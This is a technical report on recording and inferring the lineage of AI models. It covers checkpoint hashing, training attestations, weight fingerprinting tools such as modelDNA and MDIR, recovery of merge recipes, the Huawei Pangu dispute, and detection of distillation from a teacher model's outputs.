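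Independent signatures help someone who has downloaded a model check whether it is genuine, but they do less for M's owner. If an outside company merges F with its own model and leaves F out of the bill of materials, its signature on the merged file will still be valid. Distillation is even harder to track, because the company that trained X on purchased answers never had M's files and so could not have hashed them. Unless M's owner supplies the hash, X's maker can record only the product's name and the dates it bought the answers. The provider may also have changed the model behind that name in the meantime.

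### Checkpoints

Most of M's descendants are checkpoints, and they put the most strain on record-keeping. If M had one trillion weights instead of 70 billion, a checkpoint from which training can resume would take up 14 terabytes, at 14 bytes per weight (2 for the working copy and 12 for the master copy and Adam's averages). 200 of these checkpoints would take up 2.8 petabytes. Without the master copy and averages, each would take up 2 terabytes, and all 200 would take up 400 terabytes.

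Hashing this much data is manageable if many machines share the work. At 2 gigabytes a second, one process would need almost two hours to hash one checkpoint and 16 days to hash all 200. If 1,000 machines each hash their own piece of a checkpoint as they save it, each save takes about seven seconds longer. The record then has 200,000 piece hashes as well as 200 root hashes.

The laboratory could reduce total storage to 412 terabytes by keeping the full training state only for the newest checkpoint. But each trimmed checkpoint is a new artifact with a new hash, and the record also has to show what happened to the full version. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on storing models efficiently, cites reports that production systems may retain every checkpoint for traceability. Keeping every checkpoint makes M's history easier to reconstruct, but gives the laboratory 200 large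 files to protect.

A trainer can keep a checkpoint's hash after deleting the checkpoint. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying scientific training runs, commits to all the checkpoints from one pass through the data with a single hash, called a Merkle root, and keeps only the segments that a verifier later selects. Storage therefore never exceeds one pass's worth of checkpoints. The hash still commits the trainer to the deleted checkpoints, but nobody can examine their contents any more.

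A checkpoint can also be riskier than the model it led to. Developers usually wait until after pretraining to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. In NVIDIA's pipeline, for example, only the output of the last stage is the "final aligned model". A checkpoint from late in pretraining has most of the finished model's knowledge but may have had none of its safety training. If the optimizer state was saved with it, a thief can more easily continue training it. Checkpoints from the first few thousand steps also lack safety training, but they can do very little. The record should therefore include the training stage as well as the step number, and access to late pretraining checkpoints should be restricted at least as tightly as access to M.

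The number of copies of a checkpoint grows as it moves between kinds of storage. Besides the short-lived copies in the machines' memory, there may be one in fast shared storage for restarts and another in cheaper remote storage for the long term, which may have its own backups. An evaluation team may also copy the checkpoint to another cluster. All these copies have the same hash, so the hash alone can't show how many there are. Someone has to record each location and deletion separately.

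Storage systems that save space by removing duplicates complicate this further. Lan and colleagues' system splits models into tensors (the individual arrays of weights) and stores some in full and others only as differences from a similar tensor, which may belong to a different model. In a test on 2,890 models, it reduced storage by 70.5 per cent. If a laboratory stored M this way, part of F might exist only as a difference from M's weights, and the system would have to keep those weights for as long as F depended on them, even if the laboratory deleted M from the catalogue.

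### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key made a statement, and that neither the statement nor the files it identifies have changed since. It doesn't show that the statement is true, or that the signer made nothing else. For example, the laboratory could sign an attestation that it trained F on dataset H when it had also used a second dataset. The signature would verify and F's hash would match, but anyone relying on the attestation would miss one of F's parents.

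CoSAI relies on reputation to deal with false statements. Recipients decide whose claims to trust and can stop trusting anyone they catch lying. This may work for a company that publishes many models and wants people to use them. But it works less well for a developer under a deletion order, who may need to mislead a regulator only once and whose files nobody else can inspect.

The underlying standards have the same limit. Google's guarantee to users of signed models holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. SLSA has no solution for a dishonest producer of closed-source software, and most controlled models are closed. Signing a model as soon as training ends still helps against a dishonest employee who might alter it before release. CoSAI therefore recommends one attestation at the end of training and another at publication.

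### Checking that the training record is true

*Proof of learning* was an early attempt to make training records harder to fake. The trainer saves checkpoints and a log of the data used between them. A verifier picks some segments, repeats the training and checks that it leads to the next saved checkpoint. According to *SciCheck*, later researchers found ways to construct false logs that pass this check with less computation than honest training takes. A developer can also use the saved checkpoints and log to delete the influence of certain data by repeating the training without it.

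Newer protocols try to prove which data a trainer used. Some do this statistically, relying on a model's tendency to remember recent examples unusually well. As Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses*, signs that a model learned from the declared data don't rule out undeclared data. The outside company could therefore declare its other training data accurately and leave out M's answers.

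Liu and Sharma's system records every training update. It hashes the batch of data and the optimizer state, and makes a compact sketch of the weights before and after. The "after" sketch from one update has to match the "before" sketch of the next, which makes it difficult to hide extra training between the two. The system also repeats randomly chosen updates and compares the results. A false update has to change many weights to go undetected by the sketch, which makes it easier to detect when the system repeats that update.

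For a model with two billion weights, this increased training time by up to 19 per cent and memory use by up to 11 per cent. If the ratio held for M, a 90-day run would take up to 107 days, but M is about 35 times larger than the biggest model tested. The faster version of the system assumes that the trainer can't forge or take apart an obfuscated program running on the trainer's own machines.

Random replay is much better at catching large deceptions than small ones. If a verifier repeats a random 1 per cent of updates and 300 are false, it has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of repeating at least one of them. If only one update is false, the chance is 1 per cent.

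*Zero-knowledge proofs* would remove the need for sampling. They let a trainer prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the weights or data, but they are slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove.

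*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work of proving how a model was trained by restricting the proof to a small set of added weights, such as a low-rank adapter. The trainer commits to the starting model and the permitted data, and each step's proof links the hash of the state before it to the hash of the state after. Such a chain of proofs would be strong evidence that an adapter descends from a particular model.

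In Liang and colleagues' method, the trainer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the trainer proves how well the checkpoint performs on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. The method takes much less computation because the trainer doesn't have to prove the training, but it only establishes what the checkpoint can do, not which models it was derived from.

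A laboratory could also run the program that writes its lineage log in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a processor that encrypts its memory and signs a hash of the software it loads. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that this signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so an outsider can check which program is running without relying on the laboratory. Staff could not then quietly replace the logging program with one that wrote false entries.

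Training large models entirely inside the common CPU-based protected environments is often impractical, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). It proposes keeping the model's state and the checking code inside the protected environment, sending the heavy calculations to ordinary GPUs, and recomputing a random sample of their results. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that protected GPUs could not yet share a workload, whereas the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips. By August, the Blackwell benchmark described a system that encrypts the links between several GPUs. That removes the single-chip limit, though a full training cluster is a much bigger system to attest. At any scale, if someone gives the trusted program a file of M's answers labelled as human writing, it will log the file's correct hash along with the false label.

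### The missing entry

None of these methods helps with an artifact that has no entry. Suppose the laboratory copies each of M's 200 checkpoints to an archive, and its system logs each copy independently with a probability of 0.99. The probability that the record is complete is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, and on average two copies are missing. If each checkpoint passes through three kinds of storage, there are 600 copies to log and the probability falls to 0.2 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of logging all 200 original copies, the system could miss only about one copy in 3,900.

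In practice, failures are rarely independent. A single script that makes all 200 copies might have a 99 per cent chance of logging them all correctly, but if it fails, the laboratory loses track of the whole archive. That would at least be easier to notice than two missing entries.

The best remedy is to make the storage system write the log entry itself and refuse any copy that lacks one. This follows the SLSA principle of securing a few platforms thoroughly and then checking their output automatically. But the laboratory also has to block every other way of copying files, and SLSA describes such access settings as "almost impossible to get right and keep right".

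The laboratory can also scan its storage for files whose hashes are not in the log. If a scan finds each unlogged copy with a probability of 0.9, the chance of a complete record rises from 13 to 82 per cent. Scans cover only the storage the laboratory knows about, so they would miss a checkpoint on a contractor's cloud account.

A developer might hide entire training runs from an outside inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of their memory, or just its hash, ideally signed by the chip. The inspector could then check whether the declared runs account for every snapshot. The paper estimates that this method is one to five years away. The check could expose a secret fine-tune of M if the inspector knew about the chips it ran on, but it would not detect someone copying a finished checkpoint from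 one disk to another.

CycloneDX lets whoever writes a bill of materials mark its contents as complete, incomplete or unknown. "Complete" is still only a claim, and for a forward search it goes out of date as soon as someone makes another copy.

### What public records contain

Public model records are much worse than the laboratory's hypothetical log. Hugging Face's field for a parent model is optional, and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues that over 60 per cent of models on the site document no parent. Later studies found documented parents for a smaller share of models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a declared parent for 29.6 per cent of 1,922,385 models and declared training datasets for 7.1 per cent. In March 2026, Lan and colleagues found usable information about a parent for 25.8 per cent of 2,751,212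 models.

Probably only a few of the rest are original models. Lan and colleagues classify 99.6 per cent of the models on the site as fine-tuned. If that is even roughly right, most of the models with blank fields have a parent that was not recorded. Popular models have better records, yet 54.3 per cent of the most-downloaded fifth still lack this information. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a model card for only 67 per cent of models, so many have no description at all.

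The entries that do exist can mislead. Lan and colleagues note that users often copy descriptions from other models or edit them in ways that obscure the true lineage. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) discarded declared parents that it couldn't match to a model in its dataset, including generic names and local file paths. It also kept only the most-downloaded parent of each merged model, to avoid counting merges more than once. That is reasonable for statistics, but if G's other parent were a popular public model, the resulting graph would no longer connect G to M.

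Comparing weight fingerprints can expose some false entries. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool flags a model when its weights are strong evidence against its declared parent, but it can't make this check when the parent field is blank.

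## Inferring descent from the weights

A model file with no recorded parent still contains evidence of one. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so an investigator who has the file can compare it with possible ancestors. The simplest comparison treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers and computes the *cosine similarity* of the two lists, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

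Cosine similarity multiplies the numbers in matching positions of two lists of weights, adds up the results, and adjusts for the overall size of each list. Proportional lists score 1 and unrelated lists score close to 0. Bin Adil and Aamir measured 0.9998 between Llama 2 and Nous-Hermes, a public fine-tune of it. This means that fine-tuning moved the weights by about 2 per cent of their overall size.

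A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Chance can't plausibly produce a score as high as 0.998, because two lists of n independent random numbers typically score within about 1/√n of zero, or 0.0014 for half a million numbers.

Two laboratories that train the same design on similar text don't arrive at similar weights. A vast number of arrangements of the weights compute exactly the same function, and the random numbers at the start of a run largely determine which arrangement it ends up near. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, explain that switching between equivalent arrangements leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't push the weights from one to another. They trained four small models, using two random seeds and two datasets. Models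 with the same seed had clearly related weights despite learning from different text, while models with different seeds showed no significant relation, even when they had learned from the same text.

Comparing weights detects a shared starting point. Descent is the usual explanation, but two models trained separately from the same seed would also look related, even though Cisco's Constitution counts them as independent.

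### What each signal survives

Cosine similarity compares entries at matching positions, so it works only on matrices of the same shape. Researchers have developed other signals for models that differ more.

| Signal | What it compares | What it survives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Weights in the same positions | Fine-tuning and quantization | Needs matching shapes |
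| Standard-deviation curves | The spread of the weights in each layer | Long further training and some changes of structure | Unrelated models can have similar curves |
| Singular values | How strongly each matrix stretches its inputs | Fine-tuning and many equivalent rearrangements of the weights | Discards most of the detail in the matrix |
| Activation similarity | Internal states on the same inputs | Many kinds of change to the weights | Can score unrelated models highly |

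*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard-deviation curve. Each layer of a language model contains four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), which control how the model combines information from different tokens. The method computes the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, which gives four curves running from the first layer to the last. To compare two models, it rescales each curve to have the same average and spread, then computes the correlation between the models' curves. If one model has fewer layers, the method stretches its curves to fit. The curves of Llama-3.1-70B and a fine-tune of it by NVIDIA were almost identical. But each curve reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers, one per layer.

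Any matrix acts on its inputs by rotating them, stretching them along perpendicular axes and rotating them again. Its singular values are the amounts of stretching. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, square the singular values of each matrix, add them up and take the square root. They compare how the result changes from layer to layer. On more than 110 pairs of models, this method distinguished independently trained models from models of different sizes in the same series better than standard-deviation curves did.

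The improvement probably has little to do with singular values. The square root of the sum of their squares is the same as for the weights themselves. Since weights usually average close to zero, this is nearly the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, which doesn't affect correlation. A more likely reason is that Chen and colleagues also included the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately, while the older method averaged over attention matrices alone.

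To compare activations, an investigator runs both models on the same inputs and measures how similar their internal states are. REEF is the best-known method of this type, and Bin Adil and Aamir consider it the most robust to changes in a model. However, it is worse at telling related models from unrelated ones. *FNF* (2026) found that REEF's similarity measure gave high scores even to clearly unrelated models. Zhang and Goldstein compared methods on LeaFBench, a public benchmark, at thresholds that wrongly linked 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. REEF found 63.4 per cent of the related pairs, against 99.2 per cent for standard-deviation curves and 100 per cent for their own method, MDIR.

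MDIR produces a probability instead of a similarity score. It starts with each model's token-embedding matrix, which has one row of n numbers for every token the model knows. It finds the rotation that best maps one matrix onto the other and measures how closely that rotation resembles a simple reordering of the columns. The result, c, is n for a perfect match and much smaller for unrelated models. The chance that unrelated models would reach a given c is at most about

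p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

where n! allows for every possible reordering. In one test, Zhang and Goldstein gave a small Qwen model a new tokenizer, threw away its token embeddings and trained it on 12 billion tokens. Here n was 896 and c reached 325.9, so p was about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The link was not yet significant after 1.6 billion tokens, when the new embeddings had barely formed. Such a tiny p rules out coincidence, but it leaves open a shared seed and doesn't show which model came first.

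### Sampling a model with modelDNA

Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA to check any public model from a laptop. A header at the start of a model file lists the position of every matrix, and Hugging Face lets a program request any range of bytes, so the tool can read samples without downloading the rest. It takes 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive numbers from each matrix. The positions of the blocks depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape. For a model with 32 layers and seven matrices per layer, the samples total about 235 megabytes at two bytes per number, consistent with the 100 to 300 megabytes that Bin Adil and Aamir report for a model with seven billion weights, whose full file is about 15 gigabytes. The tool takes about two minutes per model.

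The tool combines four signals:

- the cosine similarity of the sampled weights;
- standard-deviation curves, which it estimates from the same samples;
- the 32 largest singular values of matrices in every fourth layer;
- the short lists of numbers that rescale or shift data between layers, which survive heavy training and are small enough to read in full.

A formula fitted to artificial examples turns these signals into a probability that the suspect descends from a given candidate. If the tool can't compute a signal, it substitutes the average for unrelated pairs, so missing evidence never makes a model look more suspicious. The tool reports a match if the probability is 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it abstains and reports that the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. It also does not choose between two candidates from the same family if their probabilities are within 0.03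 of each other. Bin Adil and Aamir accept that these rules will miss some real descendants, because they consider a false accusation worse.

The tool was tested on 15 public models whose publishers had documented the parents, and each model was compared with eight candidates. Two of the models were scored separately because the tool has known trouble with them. For each of the other 13, the true parent got the highest probability. None of 107 unrelated pairs reached 0.90. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. The paper describes the abstention band as empty, but the 0.66 score falls inside it.

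Finding no errors in 107 comparisons is encouraging, but the true error rate could still be high enough to matter. A test of this size would have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no errors even if the true rate were 2.8 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the pairs share a model, so the comparisons are not independent. Even a small error rate matters because the tool's database has 37 reference models, so each scan makes many comparisons. If the error rate were 1 per cent and errors were independent, a scan of an unrelated model against all 37 would have a 31 per cent chance of producing at least one false match.

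The tool is better at identifying a model's parent than at identifying how the parent was changed. It correctly traced Nous-Hermes to Llama 2 but labelled it a quantized copy instead of a fine-tuned one. The mistake is understandable, because rounding Mistral 7B's weights to 4 bits changed them by about 6 per cent, three times as much as fine-tuning changed those of Nous-Hermes.

SOLAR-10.7B, one of the two models scored separately, has 48 layers, which its developers built from the 32 layers of Mistral 7B. modelDNA found no match and reported that the layer counts differed. MDIR, which can compare layers one at a time, correctly found that SOLAR contained Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24. Failure to find a match with one tool is therefore only weak evidence that a model wasn't derived from another.

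### Recovering the recipe of a merge

If an investigator can name the likely parents, modelDNA can also estimate how much of each went into a merge. Because merging comes close to averaging the parents' weights, and the tool samples the same positions in every model, the merged model's samples are approximately the same weighted average of the parents' samples. Let y be the samples from the merged model, x₀ those from the shared base model, and x₁ to x_k those from the candidate parents. Then

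y ≈ a₀x₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_k x_k

and the task is to find the mixture weights a₀ and b₁ to b_k.

Fitting this equation directly works badly because fine-tunes of one base have almost identical weights. If two lists of weights have equal magnitude and a cosine similarity of 0.99, the squared magnitude of their sum is 199 times that of their difference. Only the difference contains information about how much of each went into the merge, and the much larger part they share makes it hard to detect.

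The remedy is to require the mixture weights to sum to one, as they do in any weighted average. Then a₀ = 1 − (b₁ + … + b_k), and substituting this gives

y ≈ x₀ + b₁(x₁ − x₀) + … + b_k(x_k − x₀)

y − x₀ ≈ Σ b_i (x_i − x₀)

With the shared part removed, each x_i − x₀ is the change one fine-tune made to the base model. Changes from separate training runs are usually close to perpendicular, so the fit can estimate each b_i with little interference from the others.

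The developer of Monarch-7B, a merge of three fine-tuned models, published its recipe. The estimates came within about 0.01 of it:

| Parent | Published weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.291 |

Even so, the tool classified the result as ambiguous. It reports a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30 per cent of the error left by the best single parent. An ordinary fine-tune can show an improvement of about 25 per cent when the fit includes an irrelevant relative. Monarch's improvement was only 21.9 per cent, largely because its merging method randomly discards some of each parent's changes. Two of its parents also differed from the base in very similar ways, which normally makes their shares hard to separate.

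In another test, the tool recovered a recipe that varied by layer. For NeuralPipe-7B, a merge of two Mistral fine-tunes, the estimated shares in the attention matrices had a 0.999 correlation with the published curve.

The method depends heavily on the list of candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B, and when the list included Monarch-7B, the fit gave that model all the weight. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, the fit gave one of them a weight of 0.44, which reflects shared ancestry but not how the model was made. To decompose G, the laboratory would therefore need the weights of both F and the outside parent.

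Weight comparisons might even detect the merge that took only 1 per cent of its weights from M. If the two parents' weights are unrelated and similar in size, the merged model's cosine similarity with M should be about 0.01, roughly seven times the typical chance value for one sampled matrix. An investigator who already suspected M could probably find the link by pooling many matrices. modelDNA would not report the link, because the overall score would be far too low.

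### Working out which model came first

Most measures of similarity between two models are symmetric, so they can't show which model is the parent. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a third model from the same family, called the witness.

Suppose a parent model p has two fine-tunes, i and j, made by adding the changes u and v to its weights. The directions from p to i and j are u and v, which are usually almost perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is close to zero. The directions from i to p and j are −u and v − u, which point partly the same way because both contain −u. If u and v are perpendicular and equally large, the cosine similarity of these two directions is 0.71. To decide whether p or i is the parent, the rule is to compute the cosine similarity of the directions from each to the other two models, and choose the one with the lower value.

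If λ is the size of u divided by the size of v, the overlap measured from the child is

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

which exceeds ρ exactly when ρ < λ/2. The rule can therefore fail if the two fine-tunes changed the parent in similar ways, or if the child changed much less than the witness did.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models in 16 families. With one witness, it identified the parent in 95.3 per cent of parent–child pairs, compared with 76.9 per cent for a rule that chooses the model with the smaller weights. The average overlap was 0.023 measured from parents and 0.553 measured from children. Averaging over all available witnesses raised accuracy to 99.4 per cent. A variant based on singular-value decomposition found the original base model in all 16 families.

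These figures come from a favourable setting. The labels came from information that developers supply on Hugging Face, and most of the families were one base model and its direct fine-tunes. The method also assumes that the models are already known to be related. It was less reliable at telling a parent and child from two siblings, with an average accuracy of 82.4 per cent across the two types. An investigator who confuses these two relationships could conclude that one developer copied another when both had started from the same public model.

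People may also lie about the direction of descent to claim credit. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider someone who obtains a close relative of a successful model, such as its grandparent, and presents it as the parent. Because high similarity between the two models would seem to support this claim, their test also checks whether the difference in weights accounts for the difference in the knowledge the models encode.

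### Rebuilding a family tree

Ogawa and colleagues attempted the harder task of finding every parent in a model family at once. They used the probabilities that models assign to given answers instead of the models' weights. Some services provide these probabilities even when the weights are private.

They built 25 trees of seven or nine models from three base models. Each step fine-tuned a model on one task, such as translation or summarizing. For every possible parent and child, they measured how much more probable the child found the correct answers in each task. With the true parent, only one task should show a clear rise. With a grandparent, two should rise, and with the direction reversed, at least one should fall. Their TRACE-Edge method therefore scores each possible link as

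largest rise − the larger of (second-largest rise, largest fall)

and finds the tree with the highest total. A second method, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks that each model seems to have learned and looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter. The table shows the share of models for which each method found the right parent, given the base model.

| Method | Tested on the training examples | Tested on new examples |
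|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Similarity of outputs | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| Guessing that the base is every model's parent | 31.7% | 31.7% |

The methods do much worse without the training examples, which an outside investigator would rarely have. They also require a complete set of models and a list of all the tasks.

Access to the weights makes inferring descent much easier. For comparison, Ogawa and colleagues linked the models by the distance between their weights and recovered every link in all 25 trees. The links had no direction, but an investigator who knows the base model can work out the complete tree, because every link must point away from that model. Real families are harder to reconstruct because some members are missing and merges such as G have two parents.

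### Nemotron and Qwen

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares models in pairs, combining five weight signals into a score from 0 to 1, with 0.70 as the threshold for a match. In Cisco's benchmark, it found 51 of the 55 related pairs and made no false links among the 56 unrelated ones. The causes of the four misses included drastic distillation and complete replacement of the vocabulary. The kit's first stage can classify two models as related because their architecture descriptions are identical, which seems to conflict with Cisco's own rule that a shared architecture doesn't establish descent.

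Cisco and VAIL, a company that identifies models by their behaviour, then looked for Qwen's influence across NVIDIA's Nemotron family. NVIDIA states in its documentation that it built some Nemotron models from Qwen weights, some from Llama weights and some from its own. Chang and colleagues found each Nemotron model's nearest neighbours in two catalogues and counted how many were Qwen models. Cisco compared weights and used the 15 nearest of 184 models. VAIL compared the models' numerical responses to fixed inputs and used the 100 nearest of 1,159.

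| Documented source of the weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

A group's *enrichment* is its share divided by Qwen's share of the catalogue. For models built on Qwen weights, it was 1.74 by weights (95 per cent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02) and 1.89 by behaviour (1.53 to 2.24). For all Nemotron models together, the weight-based figure was 1.27, with an interval that just included 1, the value for no enrichment. Both methods ranked the three groups in the order the documentation implies, and randomly shuffling the labels almost never reproduced this result.

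This is good evidence that traces of Qwen survive NVIDIA's further training, but weak evidence about any one model. An enrichment of 1.74 means that about three of a model's 15 nearest neighbours were Qwen models, compared with the two or so expected from Qwen's share of the catalogue. Models built on Qwen weights had between one and five Qwen neighbours, as did models built on NVIDIA's own weights. At least one model built on Qwen had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours by behaviour.

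Models can resemble each other because their developers used the same data, tokenizer, design or teacher, so a high enrichment does not identify its cause. NVIDIA's own-weight models had an enrichment of 1.37 by behaviour but 0.99 by weights. Learning from Qwen's text could produce this pattern, as could differences between the two catalogues. Chang and colleagues therefore took each model's ancestry from NVIDIA's documentation and used the fingerprints only to check whether they agreed with it.

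### The Pangu dispute

The best-known public accusation based on weight fingerprints had no such documentation. On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its feed-forward matrices for each token. Four days later Yoon and colleagues, writing as the Honest AGI Community, posted their paper on standard-deviation curves. They alleged that Huawei had made the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by *upcycling*, which means converting an ordinary model to a mixture of experts and training it further.

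The correlation between the two models' curves averaged 0.927 (0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output). Most pairs in a comparison of 12 models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues found similar patterns in the feed-forward matrices, and showed that the curves persisted through a documented case of upcycling within the Qwen family.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab also said that its developers had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Shared code could explain similarities in the software, but it wouldn't by itself give two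 separately trained models similar weights. The analysis was then deleted from GitHub, though The Decoder reported that an archived copy remained available.

The correlation is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, many from the same few families, which is too small a sample to show how often unrelated models exceed 0.9. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so models that shared only a developer and training methods could come close to Pangu's score. Chen and colleagues later found that when models were compared by these curves, the scores for independently trained models overlapped with those for different-sized models in the same series, even around 0.92. They had rescaled their scores, so that figure isn't directly comparable with 0.927, but the overlap shows that relying on this signal alone is risky. Still,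 the method's strong results on LeaFBench make it hard to dismiss the match as noise.

Huawei had published the weights, so anyone could recompute the correlation, but outsiders had no evidence of how Huawei had trained the model. A signed series of early checkpoints, with enough of the data to repeat some of the training between them, could have shown whether the model began from random numbers or from Qwen. The public record contains neither such evidence nor an independent finding. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE as a model "of unclear origin".

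### When weights are unavailable or unrelated

Weight-based methods require the suspect model's weights, which companies often keep private. Shang and colleagues suggest that an owner could first compare the two models' answers and, if these look suspicious, seek access to the weights through the courts. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) presents a test for that first step. The test asks both models multiple-choice questions that the original gets wrong in unusual ways, and counts how often the suspect chooses the same wrong answers. On 770 pairs of models, it identified 87.8 per cent of the related pairs and wrongly linked 1 per cent of the unrelated ones.

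Even with the weights, a negative result doesn't prove independence. Deliberate alteration can defeat some fingerprints, including ones that researchers had believed were robust.

Distillation is a more basic obstacle because it can hide descent even when nobody tries to conceal it. If the student S and the outside company's model X started from weights unrelated to M's, comparing their finished weights with M's will not reveal that they learned from M's answers.

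## Detecting that a model was trained on another's outputs

To show that the outside company trained X on M's answers, the laboratory needs evidence other than weights. Its *usage logs* record which accounts sent questions to M and what M answered. M's answers may contain a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that a model can learn by training on them. X may also predict M's text better than the rest of X's training would explain.

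Logs are evidence of which answers M gave, but evidence that X was trained on them has to come from X's behaviour. A watermark can link that behaviour to M's answers, but only if the laboratory was already using one when the company collected them.

### Comparing a student with its earlier self

The obvious behavioural test of whether model X was trained on model M's outputs is to measure how well X predicts text that M wrote. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −log p over all the tokens in the text, where p is the probability X gives to each token based on the tokens before it. A student should have a low loss on its teacher's text. But some text is easy for any model to predict, so a low loss is weak evidence of which model was the teacher.

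Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with a *reference model*, ideally a version of the student from before the suspected distillation. Their score for a candidate teacher's text is

score = −(ℓ_S − ℓ_R)

where ℓ_S is the loss under the student and ℓ_R is the loss under the reference model. A positive score means that the student predicts the text better than its earlier version did.

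Suppose there are two candidate teachers. One writes short, plain answers and the other writes long, unusual reasoning, and the student learned from the second.

| Candidate teacher | Loss under the student | Loss under the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain writer | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Unusual writer (the real teacher) | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.30 |

The unusual writer seems the more likely teacher, because its tokens have a typical probability of 0.41 under the student, up from 0.30 under the reference model. The student's loss alone would suggest the plain writer, whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.55 under the student. But the plain writer's text was already almost as predictable under the reference model.

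To test the score, Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small models, each time using roughly 1,000 answers from one of three teachers: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. They kept the 19 students that had improved at maths. Using questions that were not in the training set, they correctly identified the teacher of all 19 from four candidates. When they used only the student's loss, they did worse than guessing, identifying the teacher for two of Llama's seven students and none of the other twelve.

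When Rawat and colleagues tested a student every 16 training examples, the score identified each of the three teachers after only 32. However, the student had trained on nothing else since the reference version. If a company mixed 32 of M's answers into a million other documents, the signal would probably be far too weak to find.

The harder test used seven public models whose makers had disclosed the teacher. DeepSeek had distilled six from R1, its reasoning model, and academic researchers had trained the seventh on R1's reasoning. The ten candidate teachers included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The method correctly identified R1 for all seven without access to the original questions or training recipes.

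### Where the method fails

R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On one set of test questions, the reasoning and answer together averaged 5,086 words, and the answer alone averaged 284. When Rawat and colleagues gave the method only R1's final answers, the method's accuracy on the seven public models fell to zero.

The method identified Llama-3.3-70B, which writes no separate reasoning, from its ordinary answers every time, so short answers are probably not the problem. But R1's students had learned mostly from its reasoning, so that was the text they had become better at predicting. Many providers of closed models show customers only the answer or a summary of the reasoning. M's owner can generate M's full reasoning for a test, but a regulator can't without the owner's help.

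Unusual instructions to the teacher also weaken the signal. When Llama wrote the training answers in a special maths format that changed its style, the method identified Llama as the teacher of only two of four students. It identified Llama for three of them when it first showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers.

Picking the most likely teacher from a list is also easier than deciding whether the real teacher is on the list. To decide this, Rawat and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest average scores and set a threshold for it. They tested all 19 students on two sets of questions, once with the real teacher on the list and once without it, for a total of 76 cases. Guessing would be right half the time.

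| How they set the threshold | Correct decisions | Students falsely matched after removing the real teacher |
|---|---|---|
| From other students, with every teacher represented | 82.9% | 0 of 19 |
| From students of other teachers only | 60.5% | 5 of 19 |

Thresholds transfer poorly because the size of the gap depends mainly on the teacher. All students of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, which write out their reasoning, showed large gaps. The gaps for Llama's seven students were so small that the full detection test, which also required statistical significance on both sets of questions, detected only one of them. A threshold low enough to include such students can produce false matches elsewhere. Rawat and colleagues treat this explanation as suggestive because they tested only three teachers.

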